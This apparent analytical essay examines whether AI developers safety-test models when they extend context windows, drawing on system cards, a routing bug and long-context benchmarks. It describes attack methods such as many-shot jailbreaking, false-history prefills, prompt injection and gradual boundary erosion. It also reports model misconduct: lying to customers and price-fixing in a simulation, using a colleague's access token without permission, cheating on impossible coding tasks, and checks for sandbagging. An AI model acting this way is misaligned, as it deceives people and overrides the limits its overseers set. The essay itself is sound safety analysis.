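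OpenAI raised the default context length with the next generation. It released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*). The launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, has a section on deploying the model safely. On 12 October, 13 days later, Sottiaux announced that the default in Codex and in Work, another OpenAI product, would rise from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens. The maximum stayed at a million, and users could still set a higher or lower limit than the default.

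The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the details in *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026). Sottiaux said that OpenAI had tested the new length thoroughly and that it was the "sweet spot" between experience and performance for the vast majority of users. Codex would need compaction much less often and would handle tasks that depend on many details better. OpenAI also stopped charging subscribers extra for long contexts with this model. The report gives no purpose for the testing beyond this balance of experience and performance, and it doesn't mention a safety test at 500,000 tokens or a new or revised safety document.

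A new default may not need a safety test if the maximum context window has not changed. The new default probably makes little difference to deliberate misuse, because an attacker who wanted a million tokens could already choose them, and a test at the maximum would cover that case.

The default matters for accidents because they happen to people who never open the settings. In a programming session that grows to 450,000 tokens, Codex would have summarised the history at least once under the old default, whereas under the new one the model works with all of it. That could make the session safer, since an early instruction such as "don't touch the customer database" stays in the window word for word. It could also make it riskier, since that instruction is now followed by hundreds of thousands of tokens of code and error messages. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone which effect is larger, and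 OpenAI moved a whole class of users to the new default in a day.

The results of the September safety tests also apply to the new default if OpenAI let its agents' context grow to the full million tokens during testing. If OpenAI instead used the product's settings at the time, which compacted context at around 272,000 tokens, it tested a setup that most Codex users no longer had two weeks later.

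## Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4 goes from 200,000 to one million tokens, August 2025

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 with a system card and a context window of 200,000 tokens. On 12 August it began offering the same model with a one-million-token window. Google and OpenAI had introduced their million-token windows with new models, which they had to test anyway. Anthropic kept the model's name and announced no other change to it, so this launch is the clearest example of what a company publishes when only the window grows.

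### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) mostly describes uses for the longer context window. Customers could load more than 75,000 lines of code or dozens of research papers in one request. They could also build agents that kept their whole history across hundreds of tool calls, in which a model runs a program or fetches a document. Sean Ward, head of the software company iGent AI, described "multi-day sessions on real-world codebases".

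Anthropic mentioned no safety tests, risks or new safeguards in the announcement, and the page still had nothing on safety in June 2026. Anthropic also gave no usefulness scores, only praise from two customers. The newsletter Every got access a week early and ran another needle-in-a-haystack test before launch. According to its *Vibe Check* (2025), it hid two film scenes in a million tokens of text and asked Claude to find them.

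Anthropic first opened the beta to customers on Tier 4 or with custom rate limits, which in practice meant larger accounts. It said others would get access "over the coming weeks" and named no test result that might delay this. Large customers are probably easier to identify and cut off than anonymous ones, so the restriction may have temporarily reduced misuse, whatever its purpose.

The price may have done the same. Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $6 for longer ones. Willison (2025) had not seen it vary a price by context length before. Filling the window once cost about $6 before discounts, compared with 10 cents for GPT-4.1 nano, so trying hundreds of jailbreaks of that length would have cost more than $1,000. The only reason Anthropic gave for the surcharge was the extra computation. In March 2026 it made the million-token window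 available at the standard price for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (Willison, 2026).

### Which changes got a document

The system card for Claude Sonnet 4, which also covers the larger Claude Opus 4, has a list of changes at the front. The September 2025 version lists two entries, and neither covers the million-token context window. On 16 July, Anthropic added a footnote and fixed some formatting, including a semicolon that should have been a comma. On 2 September, three weeks after the million-token beta opened, it corrected the results of a test in which a programming agent gets an impossible task and may cheat to appear to finish it.

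Anthropic had treated another change differently. On 5 August, a week before the beta, it published the *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Opus 4 that it described as "incremental improvements". Opus 4.1 had not advanced enough to require new tests for dangerous capabilities under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, but Anthropic ran automated versions of them anyway.

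Anthropic also repeated a shortened set of its other safety tests. Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.76% of single harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, and wrongly refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless ones. In a separate audit, another Claude model played the user in 1,160 simulated conversations with each tested model, mostly in extreme scenarios such as a request for help acquiring nuclear weapons. Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4.

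Anthropic published a new safety document with fresh results for a small model update, but added no entry to the existing document when it increased Sonnet 4's context window fivefold. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic issued these documents for new models and didn't count a longer window as one. This is somewhat reasonable, since raising the limit on the same model shouldn't change its answer to a one-line question.

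It is less certain whether Sonnet 4 was exactly the same model at a million tokens. The Claude 3 models could already accept that many in 2024, which suggests that Anthropic could have extended Sonnet 4 without further training. However, Anthropic did not say in the announcement how it made the change.

Anthropic expected Opus 4.1 to behave much as before because of how it had built the model, so it ran only a "lightweight follow-up assessment" to catch large, unexpected shifts. It ran the single-request tests only in English to save effort. The same reasoning would have suited the longer window, since a company that expects a longer window to make no difference to safety could check that expectation with a similar assessment.

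None of this shows what Anthropic tested internally, and the card could be well out of date. Anthropic published the correct figures for the impossible-task test in the addendum on 5 August but took another four weeks to correct the card. Going by the announcement and the list of changes, the answer to all five questions about a launch is no, except that the announcement names the new window. Google and OpenAI had at least published retrieval scores at a million tokens.

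### How far the earlier results could stretch

Without new results, a customer who wanted to know how Sonnet 4 behaved at 800,000 tokens had to rely on the tests from May. In those tests, Sonnet 4 responded harmlessly to 98.99% of single harmful requests in several languages. Anthropic's examples of these requests are one sentence long, such as a 12-word question about how to develop ransomware.

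These results depend a good deal on the prompts. By September, Anthropic had refreshed some of them, added new subjects and dropped the other languages, and Sonnet 4 scored 98.22%. Its rate of harmful responses had risen from about 1.0% to 1.8%, more than the stated margins of error would explain. As far as anyone knows, the rise came from the changes to the prompts, not from a change in the model. If modest revisions to short prompts can change the rate that much, it would be rash to assume that half a million tokens of preceding text would have no effect.

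Sonnet 4's results also varied by mode. On the September version of the test, it gave harmful responses 2.5% of the time in standard mode and 1.0% in extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Users can switch between the two modes, and Anthropic publishes a separate score for each.

The August audit is more useful for judging longer inputs, because Anthropic included Sonnet 4 for comparison and the conversations ran from 24 to 64 turns. But a 64-turn conversation would have to average more than 3,100 tokens a turn, or over 2,000 words, to pass 200,000 tokens. An agent reading files could easily reach that average, but simulated chats rarely do, so the audit's conversations probably stayed well inside the old window.

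Anthropic had also assessed Sonnet 4 for dangerous capabilities when the model had the shorter window. It released the model under AI Safety Level 2, the lower of the two safeguard levels used for the Claude 4 models, because Sonnet 4 had not improved enough in the relevant areas to need the higher level.

The longer window probably added only a little to the risk. A determined person could already have given the model technical papers in batches, or had an agent look them up one at a time. Anthropic had also been cautious in May, basing its assessment on the best score that any version of the model reached during training. But the main selling point of the long window was that it worked better than batches. Anthropic told customers that Sonnet 4 could now analyse relationships across hundreds of documents "while maintaining full context".

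### The routing error

The longer window affected some people who had not asked for it. On 5 August, a week before the beta opened, Anthropic's systems began sending some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for the coming million-token version. *Model output quality* (2025), a report on Anthropic's status page, confirms that this made some answers worse from 5 August to 4 September, especially from 29 August.

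Anthropic explained the fault in a post-mortem on 17 September. According to an unofficial summary of McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misrouted many more requests. The share peaked at 16% of requests in one hour on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix two weeks later.

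About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even at an error rate of 0.8%, with each message routed independently, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. The actual errors came in clusters because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. This is worse for an agent than for someone asking unrelated questions, because each step of an agent's work builds on the last.

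Customers who bought Claude through other companies were mostly unaffected. The problem affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

It is still unclear why servers set up for long inputs gave worse answers to short ones. Two other faults overlapped with the routing error in late August. One put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other disrupted how the software picked the next token. Both affected Sonnet 4, or probably did, so user complaints from that time can't show how much harm the routing error did by itself.

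Some openly available models have a similar trade-off. In instructions for one of its Qwen models, preserved in the edit *remove part about long context modifications*, Alibaba explains how to extend a window of 32,768 tokens by a factor of four. It warns that the serving software applies the same factor to inputs of any length, "potentially impacting performance on shorter texts". The model then processes even a ten-word question with position numbers rescaled for a document of 130,000 tokens. Anthropic may have done something quite different, but the Qwen example shows that extending a model's window on the server can worsen performance on short inputs.

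A developer that extends a context window therefore needs to test very long prompts and also rerun its ordinary short safety tests on the servers that provide the longer window. Customers with a million-token window also use it for short requests, and even a session that ends at 900,000 tokens begins with a few hundred. Anthropic would have missed this fault if, before the beta, it had tested only very long inputs or had run short tests only on the old servers.

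Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and holds them to what it calls "strict equivalence standards", so that a customer should get answers of the same quality from each. With two window sizes, there could be six setups to check instead of three. It would be natural to apply the same standard to window sizes, so that a short question gets an equally good and equally safe answer whether the server accepts 200,000 tokens or a million.

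### Why the tests missed it

Anthropic's own checks did not find the problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company identified the faults only after many users complained. Some of them suspected Anthropic of quietly changing its models or weakening them to save money, but the company denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load.

Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the finished program will give full marks to a model that made a mistake halfway through and then fixed it, even if the user lost an hour. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited its engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong, unless users had submitted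 them as feedback.

McAllister also acknowledges that Anthropic had no clear way to connect online complaints with recent changes to its systems. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, the engineers did not immediately see the link. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look contradictory.

Safety evaluations were among the checks that missed the drop in quality. Anthropic described a loss of quality, and there is no evidence that the misdirected requests led Sonnet 4 to refuse less or to help anyone do harm. The safety scores may have stayed steady because safe behaviour did. Still, an average score can hide a fault that affects few requests. If answers from the wrong servers had scored 20 points lower on a safety test, and the test prompts had been routed in the same way as customers' requests, misdirecting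 0.8% of them would have lowered the overall score by 0.16 points. That is less than the margin of error of 0.23 points on Sonnet 4's result in May. At 16%, the drop would have been 3.2 points and hard to miss, but only for someone running the test at around that hour.

Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would continuously run quality tests on the systems that serve customers to catch problems such as context-window routing errors. According to InfoQ, the software engineer Mike Hearn criticised this response. He saw no sign of unit tests, which automatically check individual pieces of code, and complained that Anthropic was simply going to rely more heavily on evaluations. His example was the token-picking fault, but the point applies even better to routing. A check that no short request reaches a long-context server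 doesn't have to judge the quality of an answer, and it could have raised an alarm on 5 August.

Continuous testing on live systems would also be useful for safety. A system card describes a model at release, on whatever servers the developer used for the tests. If Anthropic also ran a few of its harmful and harmless test requests continuously on each type of server, it might detect within days a change in refusals caused by the serving setup.

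### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic had an opportunity to publish safety results for long inputs when it released its next Sonnet model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the end of September 2025 with a new system card of around 150 pages. By January 2026 it was serving a million-token version of the model, which had an hour of technical trouble, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026).

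The card has no section on long inputs. For single requests, Anthropic again reports separate results for standard and extended thinking, but not for different input lengths. Sonnet 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.29% of the harmful requests, compared with 98.22% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic says such tests are becoming "saturated", meaning that good models all score too close to perfect to be distinguished, and it had put more work into ambiguous requests and multi-turn conversations. Placing the old requests after several hundred thousand tokens of other text might have made them informative again.

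Some of the card's other tests could have run past 200,000 tokens, including attempts to misuse Claude Code, attacks hidden in the output of tools, and exercises in breaking into simulated computer networks. A customer would still have had trouble finding any such result, whereas the first table of results shows the scores for the two thinking modes side by side.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 under AI Safety Level 3, the higher standard it had applied to Opus 4, because the model outperformed Opus 4.1 on many tests and Anthropic could not rule out that it needed the extra protection. The million-token version of Sonnet 4.5 therefore had stronger safeguards than the version of Sonnet 4 offered in the August beta. Anthropic did not mention the size of the context window when it explained the decision.

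## Anthropic: what the Claude Opus system cards of 2026 test at full length

Anthropic published much more about long inputs with Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026 with a million-token window in beta. The system card is more than 200 pages long and reports how well the model uses that window in a "Long Context" section under capabilities. The safety chapters have no such section, but some of their tests involved long inputs, and in one case Anthropic noticed that context length had changed a result.

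### Two tests of long-context ability

The first test, MRCR v2, is a corrected version of the retrieval test that OpenAI used for GPT-4.1. Anthropic used the hardest setting, which puts eight identical requests in each conversation, while OpenAI's published scores are for two. The score measures how closely the model's answer matches the correct text.

The search version of GraphWalks is the task OpenAI gave GPT-4.1, listing the points a given number of steps away in a network. In the parents version, the model must list every point that links directly to a given one. The score, called F1, combines precision *P* (the share of the listed points that are right) with recall *R* (the share of the right points that the model listed):

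F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the correct list has ten points and the model names eight, six of them correctly, then *P* is 0.75, *R* is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67. The table gives all scores out of 100.

| Test | Input length in tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, eight requests | 128,000 to 256,000 | 91.9 | 10.8 |
| MRCR v2, eight requests | 524,000 to 1,024,000 | 78.3 | 18.5 |
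| GraphWalks, search | 256,000 | 61.5 | 44.9 |
| GraphWalks, search | half 256,000, half 1,024,000 | 41.2 | 25.6 |
| GraphWalks, parents | 256,000 | 95.1 | 81.0 |
| GraphWalks, parents | half 256,000, half 1,024,000 | 71.1 | 50.2 |

Anthropic labels the mixed GraphWalks rows "1M", but each covers 100 problems of 256,000 tokens and 100 of 1,024,000. If every problem counts equally, the score on the longer ones alone follows from the other two figures. For the search version it is

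2 × 41.2 − 61.5 = 20.9,

and for the parents version it is 47.1. On this calculation, Opus 4.6 lost about two-thirds of its search score and half of its parents score as the input grew fourfold. Its MRCR score fell by only about 15% between the two length ranges. A buyer who looked only at MRCR would get a much better impression of the model at full length than one who looked at GraphWalks.

The table also shows that Sonnet 4.5 scored only 18.5 on MRCR near the top of its million-token window, a result missing from that model's own card.

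Some of the test problems were slightly too long for the million-token window, so Anthropic used an internal setting that let the model accept more text than any customer could send. Anthropic also corrected two faults in GraphWalks. OpenAI's suggested scoring gave zero to a model that correctly answered that no points qualified, and the wording of the search task was ambiguous. Because of these corrections, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with those OpenAI published for GPT-4.1.

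### Nearly 1,000 conversations

For the multi-turn safety tests, Anthropic used 98 test cases in ten risk areas, including deadly weapons, cyber harm and influence operations. Its policy experts specify the tactics and aims of a simulated user, and another Claude model writes that user's messages. Anthropic ran each case ten times, varying details such as persona and tone, for a total of 980 conversations. It reports how often the model responded appropriately throughout, but not how long the conversations were in tokens.

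The printed excerpts allow a rough estimate. In a conversation about files for 3D-printed firearms, the fifth exchange has about 215 words, 67 from the user and the rest from Opus 4.6. Another excerpt reaches a seventh exchange and then continues for "several more turns", so twelve exchanges is a reasonable guess for a long conversation. At three quarters of a word per token, that makes

12 × 215 ÷ 0.75 = 3,440 tokens,

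or about 0.3% of a million-token window. Some replies were longer, including one that describes 15 invented customers. But even if the average exchange were three times as long, the conversation would fill only about 1% of the window. All 980 conversations placed end to end would fill it between three and ten times.

Opus 4.6 handled these conversations about as well as Opus 4.5, with no statistically significant difference in any risk area. In the firearms case, it pointed out that the user had moved from asking it to convert a file to asking about components, then general knowledge, then outside help. To notice this, a model has to connect several earlier messages. The GraphWalks scores suggest that connecting scattered pieces of text becomes much harder for Opus 4.6 as the window fills. However, GraphWalks involves tracing links between random strings, which is a very different task from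 recognising a suspicious series of requests.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could recover when a conversation had already gone wrong. It took real conversations about suicide and self-harm that users had shared as feedback, and had each model continue them as if the earlier replies were its own. Opus 4.6 did best, although its lead over Opus 4.5 was within the margin of error. These conversations may well be longer than the simulated ones, but the card does not give their length.

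An attacker with API access can use a similar technique, sending the model a false history in which it has already helped with something harmful, in the hope that it will keep helping. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 still vulnerable to this, though less so than other models. A million-token window has room for a very long false history, but the card gives one average score for the attack and does not separate short histories from long ones.

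### Agent tests

Long inputs are more likely in the agent tests, because an agent's context fills with files, web pages and the record of its own actions. Anthropic gave the model 150 malicious coding requests, 49 malicious prompts in Claude Code and 112 harmful tasks on a simulated computer. For prompt injection, it used 389 browser scenarios and outside tests of coding, computer use and other tools. It breaks down the injection results by the number of attacker attempts and, in most cases, by whether the model used extended thinking, but not by the amount of text in the context window.

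Many of the misuse runs were probably short because the model refused. Opus 4.6 turned down 99.3% of the malicious coding requests, and an agent that refuses at the first step doesn't build up a long history. To test refusals late in a session, the tester would have to let the agent do hours of legitimate work before making the harmful request.

When the model reads a file in Claude Code, Anthropic attaches a reminder to consider whether the file is malicious. This safeguard might hold up well in a long session, because the reminder always appears next to the newest file, while the system prompt gets further away. Anthropic also added instructions to the system prompt, and with both measures in place, the refusal rate for malicious prompts rose from 83.2% to 99.6%. Anthropic tested the two together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

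A long run also doesn't always involve a long context. In BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Opus 4.6 could use up to ten million tokens per question, but Anthropic applied compaction whenever the context reached 50,000 tokens, so the model never used much more than 5% of its window. Vending-Bench 2, in which the model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, also has its own system for managing context. Andon Labs, which built the test, found that Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds. The instructions may have contributed, since the model was told it would be judged only on its bank balance. The test provides useful evidence about behaviour over thousands of decisions, but little about behaviour with a full window.

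The largest alignment test was a newer version of the automated audit that Anthropic had run on Opus 4.1. Anthropic ran about 2,400 investigations of each model and puts the total at around 100,000 model queries, or roughly 42 per investigation. One investigation could include many separate conversations. Even if all 42 queries belonged to the same conversation, each would have to add nearly 24,000 tokens to fill the context window, so few conversations can have come close to filling it.

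### Length in the risk assessment

The dangerous-capability tests contain better evidence that Anthropic used long inputs. To check whether Opus 4.6 had deliberately underperformed, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 1,000 transcripts from these tests. Sonnet 4.5 could read most of them whole, but Anthropic had to split the very long ones into chunks. A long transcript doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 was working with a long context, because a transcript can be longer than the context the model had at any one moment. Reading in chunks also makes it harder to spot a problem that depends on something much earlier in the run.

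Anthropic also compared versions of the model from different stages of training on around 200 tasks, looking for sudden falls in score, which might mean that the model had started to hide an ability. It found them on eight tasks. Anthropic attributed one fall, on a cybersecurity task, to "a quirk of model behavior in shorter contexts", because success rates did not fall when it ran the test with a longer context.

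This is the closest the card comes to a length sweep on a safety test. Contrary to the usual worry, the short context made the model look less capable of a dangerous task than it was. A developer that tests only with short contexts could underestimate what a customer with a million tokens can get the model to do. The card gives no scores or context lengths for the comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

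Anthropic also varied context and prompt lengths when it tested whether Opus 4.6 could do AI research on its own. It did this to get the model's best performance, which is the right aim when estimating the most it can do, but it doesn't report results by length. One task, making a piece of code run faster, shows how much the setup matters. The best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold.

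The model's trouble with large amounts of material played a part in the release decision, which partly answers the fifth question about a launch. The automated research tests had become too easy to show that the model was below the next risk threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Five at first thought the model could already do the job or would be able to within three months, but all five gave a different account when Anthropic followed up. Staff described weaknesses that included "difficulty maintaining context across large codebases". Better long-context performance in a later model would therefore remove one of the reasons for thinking it safe.

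People's use of the model may also have involved long inputs. In one biology trial, participants had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports, and some of them used Claude. Anthropic's engineers also used versions of Opus 4.6 for ordinary programming before release, while another model monitored about a tenth of its actions. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took reckless steps, such as using a colleague's access token without asking. Such sessions can get very long, but the system card does not show whether the problems came early or late in a session.

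### Gradual erosion in real conversations

The clearest warning about length comes from Anthropic's review of a large sample of real conversations from the Claude website and app that users had rated or its harm classifiers had flagged. One recurring problem was "ethical boundary erosion", in which a user persuades Claude over a long conversation to do something it would have refused at the start. Anthropic found this gradual erosion far more common than Claude producing unwanted material in the early turns.

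Someone with a harmful aim may keep trying after a refusal, and a longer conversation gives the model more chances to make a mistake, which may explain part of the difference. But Anthropic counts a case as erosion only if Claude would have refused the same request without the earlier conversation. The definition does not specify a length for a "long conversation", which could be far shorter than 200,000 tokens.

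Anthropic then compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 in two ways. In flagged or rated conversations from a week in late January, erosion was less common with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also took conversations in which older Claude models had given way and had each Opus model write a new reply five times. Opus 4.6 did no better than Opus 4.5 in this test. The first comparison covers whole conversations, while the second starts after much of the persuasion has already happened. Opus 4.6 may therefore be better at keeping a conversation from going wrong but no better at correcting one that already has. This explanation is tentative because Anthropic had not fully validated the method for some of its categories.

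At least some of Opus 4.6's safety training went beyond single questions. Anthropic used simulated conversations of many turns to teach the model not to get drawn into increasingly flattering or emotional exchanges. In one, the model stopped, said it had been making up stories about its own past, and raised the possibility that it was being tested.

### Whether results carry over

Anthropic's other findings show that good behaviour in short chats may not extend to new conditions. In a small pilot, an automated tester got Opus 4.6 to write detailed instructions for making mustard gas into an Excel spreadsheet. This kind of misuse was absent or much rarer in text-only conversations, and Anthropic concluded that its usual alignment training was probably less effective when the model operated a computer through its screen.

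In a prompt-injection test run by the security company Gray Swan, extended thinking unexpectedly made attacks more successful. Attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 14.8% of the time without extended thinking and 21.7% with it. In earlier Claude models, extended thinking had made attacks less successful. The increase did not appear in Anthropic's other injection tests, so it may be specific to this one, but Anthropic would not have seen it without testing both settings.

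Even a few hundred words of background can affect whether a model refuses a harmless request. Anthropic wrote harmless requests with elaborate justifications. In one, a medical student described her hospital placement before asking about the symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of these requests, compared with 0.04% of the ordinary harmless requests in English. The two sets contained different questions, but Anthropic traced much of the problem to the model's tendency to treat detailed explanations as suspicious. Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04% of the elaborate requests. This is reassuring for requests with about a page of background, but it doesn't show how the model handles a thousand pages.

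### General availability and later cards

On 13 March 2026, Anthropic made the million-token window generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This was a smaller step than the Sonnet 4 extension, because the Opus 4.6 card had covered the longer window from the start. The MRCR score of 78.3% in the announcement had already appeared in the February card. The 6 March version of the card lists four rounds of corrections, some as small as a tenth of a percentage point, but none concerns context length.

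The change still affected many customers. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* reports that they did not have to edit their code. Opus 4.6 was the default model in Claude Code for the Max, Team and Enterprise plans, while Pro subscribers and Sonnet users had to turn on the long window with a command. Many programmers therefore probably got the longer window without choosing it, much as Codex users later did when OpenAI raised its default.

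Anthropic also puts "Long context" under capabilities in its card for another Claude model, with MRCR v2 and GraphWalks as the two tests. The later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has the heading in the same place.

Limited computing power is probably not why these cards lack a length sweep. If Anthropic ran each of its 98 multi-turn cases once, after 800,000 tokens of unrelated text, the padding would total 78.4 million tokens. That is less than the combined token limit for eight of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The comparison is rough, because a model needs more computation per token when its context is long and would have to reuse the padding at every turn.

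Time may have been a tighter constraint on testing. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, first received a version on 24 January and gave no formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Anthropic says it used Opus 4.6 to fix its own evaluation software "under time pressure".

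## Meta, xAI and smaller developers: from 128,000 to ten million tokens

In July 2024, Meta extended the context window of its Llama models to 128,000 tokens with Llama 3.1. It published safety test results for long inputs and described how it had trained the models to stay safe on them. Google's announcement of its million-token preview five months earlier included no such results, and neither did OpenAI's or Anthropic's announcements in 2025. Meta, xAI and several start-ups have since advertised windows of one to ten million tokens.

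### Llama 3.1

Meta was concerned about many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills the prompt with an invented chat history of an assistant answering harmful requests, then adds a new one in the hope that the model will continue the pattern. A longer window has room for more examples. Meta trained its models on safe responses to such prompts, as described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It reported that this made the attack largely ineffective even with 256 examples and hardly affected how often the models refused harmless requests.

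Meta then built two tests for different dangers of a long context window. Many-shot tests whether the model will copy bad behaviour, by giving it a history of unsafe exchanges followed by an unrelated request. DocQA tests whether the model will help a user misuse dangerous information, by asking it questions about a long document that contains some.

The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, did better than one competitor on both tests. It was much safer than a second competitor but refused more harmless requests. Meta measured those mistaken refusals only on DocQA, because it had no harmless version of Many-shot. Meta did not name the competitors because the tests were internal and outsiders could not reproduce the results.

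Meta gives the size of the attack in examples, not tokens. To fill a window of 128,000 tokens, 256 examples would have to average

128,000 ÷ 256 = 500 tokens,

or about 375 words each. If a typical request and answer came to 100 words, the whole history would fill only about a quarter of the window. Meta's results are therefore good evidence about long inputs but not necessarily about a full window.

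They also provide little information about the smaller Llama models, which needed a larger share of safety examples in their training. For *LongSafety* (2024), outside researchers further trained the smallest, the 8B model, on long safety examples. Its scores on both long and short safety tests rose quickly over the first 400 training steps and then levelled off, so Meta's own training had evidently left room for improvement.

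Meta's testers found that multi-turn conversations mostly led to more harmful answers than single requests did. In one technique, the user starts with something fairly harmless and keeps asking for more extreme versions. Once a model had started producing harmful material, it often did not return easily to safe answers, and Meta predicted that longer windows would make this more common. A year and a half later, Anthropic found the same kind of gradual decline in safety in real conversations with Claude.

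In another trial, teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a Llama 3 model connected to a search system with hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Meta found no significant benefit from the model. But the search system gave the model only selected passages. At roughly 10,000 tokens a paper, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about a dozen papers and a window of ten million holds about a thousand, so the trial could not test what a team might do with a model that could read all the papers at once.

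### Llama 4 Scout

Nine months after Llama 3.1, Meta released Llama 4 Scout, with a context window of ten million tokens. On its *Llama 4* page, Meta promotes the window for "seamless long document analysis". According to AgentWiki's *Meta Llama 4 Scout*, which cites Meta's announcement, Meta trained the model at 256,000 tokens and relied on the model's method of encoding word order to extend the window to ten million in use. The advertised window is thus about 39 times as long as the training inputs.

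For the full length, AgentWiki cites evidence that Scout remained good at predicting the next token across ten million tokens of code, which does not test refusals. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's documents, treats the claim that Scout is "best in its class" with ten million tokens as marketing, and advises readers to interpret such claims separately from the model card's benchmark tables.

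The remedy Meta used for Llama 3.1 would be hard to apply at this length, because a training example that filled Scout's window would be far longer than the inputs Meta trained the model on. The attack could also use far more examples of unsafe behaviour, since ten million tokens hold 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, compared with the 256 that Meta reported on in 2024. A safety result for Scout is therefore hard to interpret unless the input length is reported with it.

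It was also hard to tell at launch how well Scout handled long inputs. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison ran the model through Groq, a company that hosts models, and asked it to summarise a long online discussion. Scout followed his instructions but wrote only 630 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a much better summary of 5,584 tokens. Willison was reluctant to blame the model, which had been out for only a few hours, because the hosts might not yet have configured it properly for long prompts. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* gives the context length as ten million tokens, though a host may offer less, as with other models.

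### Muse Ember

Meta's latest small model, Muse Ember, came out on 9 November 2026 with a million-token window. Meta sells access to it through its own API, which gives the company control over the window that it lacked with Scout. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends Ember for work that agents repeat all day, including tool calls, extracting information and reading long documents. On GDP.pdf-AA, a test of professional work with long documents, Ember scored 22.8, level with GPT-6 Luna and two points ahead of Claude Haiku 5.5. The results table covers agents, coding, images and general ability, but does not break down any score by input length.

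Meta triples its input price from $0.10 to $0.30 per million tokens for requests above 200,000 tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026). Filling the window still costs at most 30 cents, and text the system has recently processed costs 1.2 cents per million tokens. Running the same million-token prompt with a thousand different endings would therefore cost about $12 in input charges, half as much as with GPT-4.1 nano, so input cost is no obstacle to a length sweep.

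Meta published a separate evaluation report with Ember. It had promised in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026) to release safety reports, including on areas where its evaluations fell short. Its reports are now far more detailed than the safety section of the Llama 3.1 paper. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), on a larger model in the same family, runs to more than 100 pages and covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, jailbreaks, prompt injection and the model's general behaviour. Its contents list has no heading on input length, whereas the Llama 3.1 paper had a passage on "long-context safety". The agent tests or the appendix on how Meta configured its evaluations may still cover long inputs.

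Meta offered Muse Spark both in its Meta AI assistant and through an API, where developers can write their own instructions and connect their own tools. In the Muse Spark report, Meta centred its assessment on the API because this gave users the most freedom, and treated the result as a conservative upper bound on the added risk from its other products. By the same reasoning, a developer could test at the longest context window it sells. Anthropic found a task on which a short context made Opus 4.6 look less capable. But a very full window could also make a model too confused to help an attacker, so a developer would need to test a few intermediate lengths as well to find the worst case.

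Meta also used the tests in deciding whether to release Muse Spark 1.1. It could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was a high risk for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks. It released the model after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and it checked that the existing safeguards still worked in the new API setting. Extending a context window could prompt the same kind of check.

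### Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.20

xAI released Grok 4 Fast in September 2025 with a window of two million tokens. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, is seven pages long and mentions neither the window nor the length of any test input. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from 7 April, covers more behaviour but is equally silent on length. The table gives the main results that appear in both cards, for Grok 4 Fast with reasoning switched on and for Grok 4.20 working as a single agent.

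| Test | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0% | 0% |
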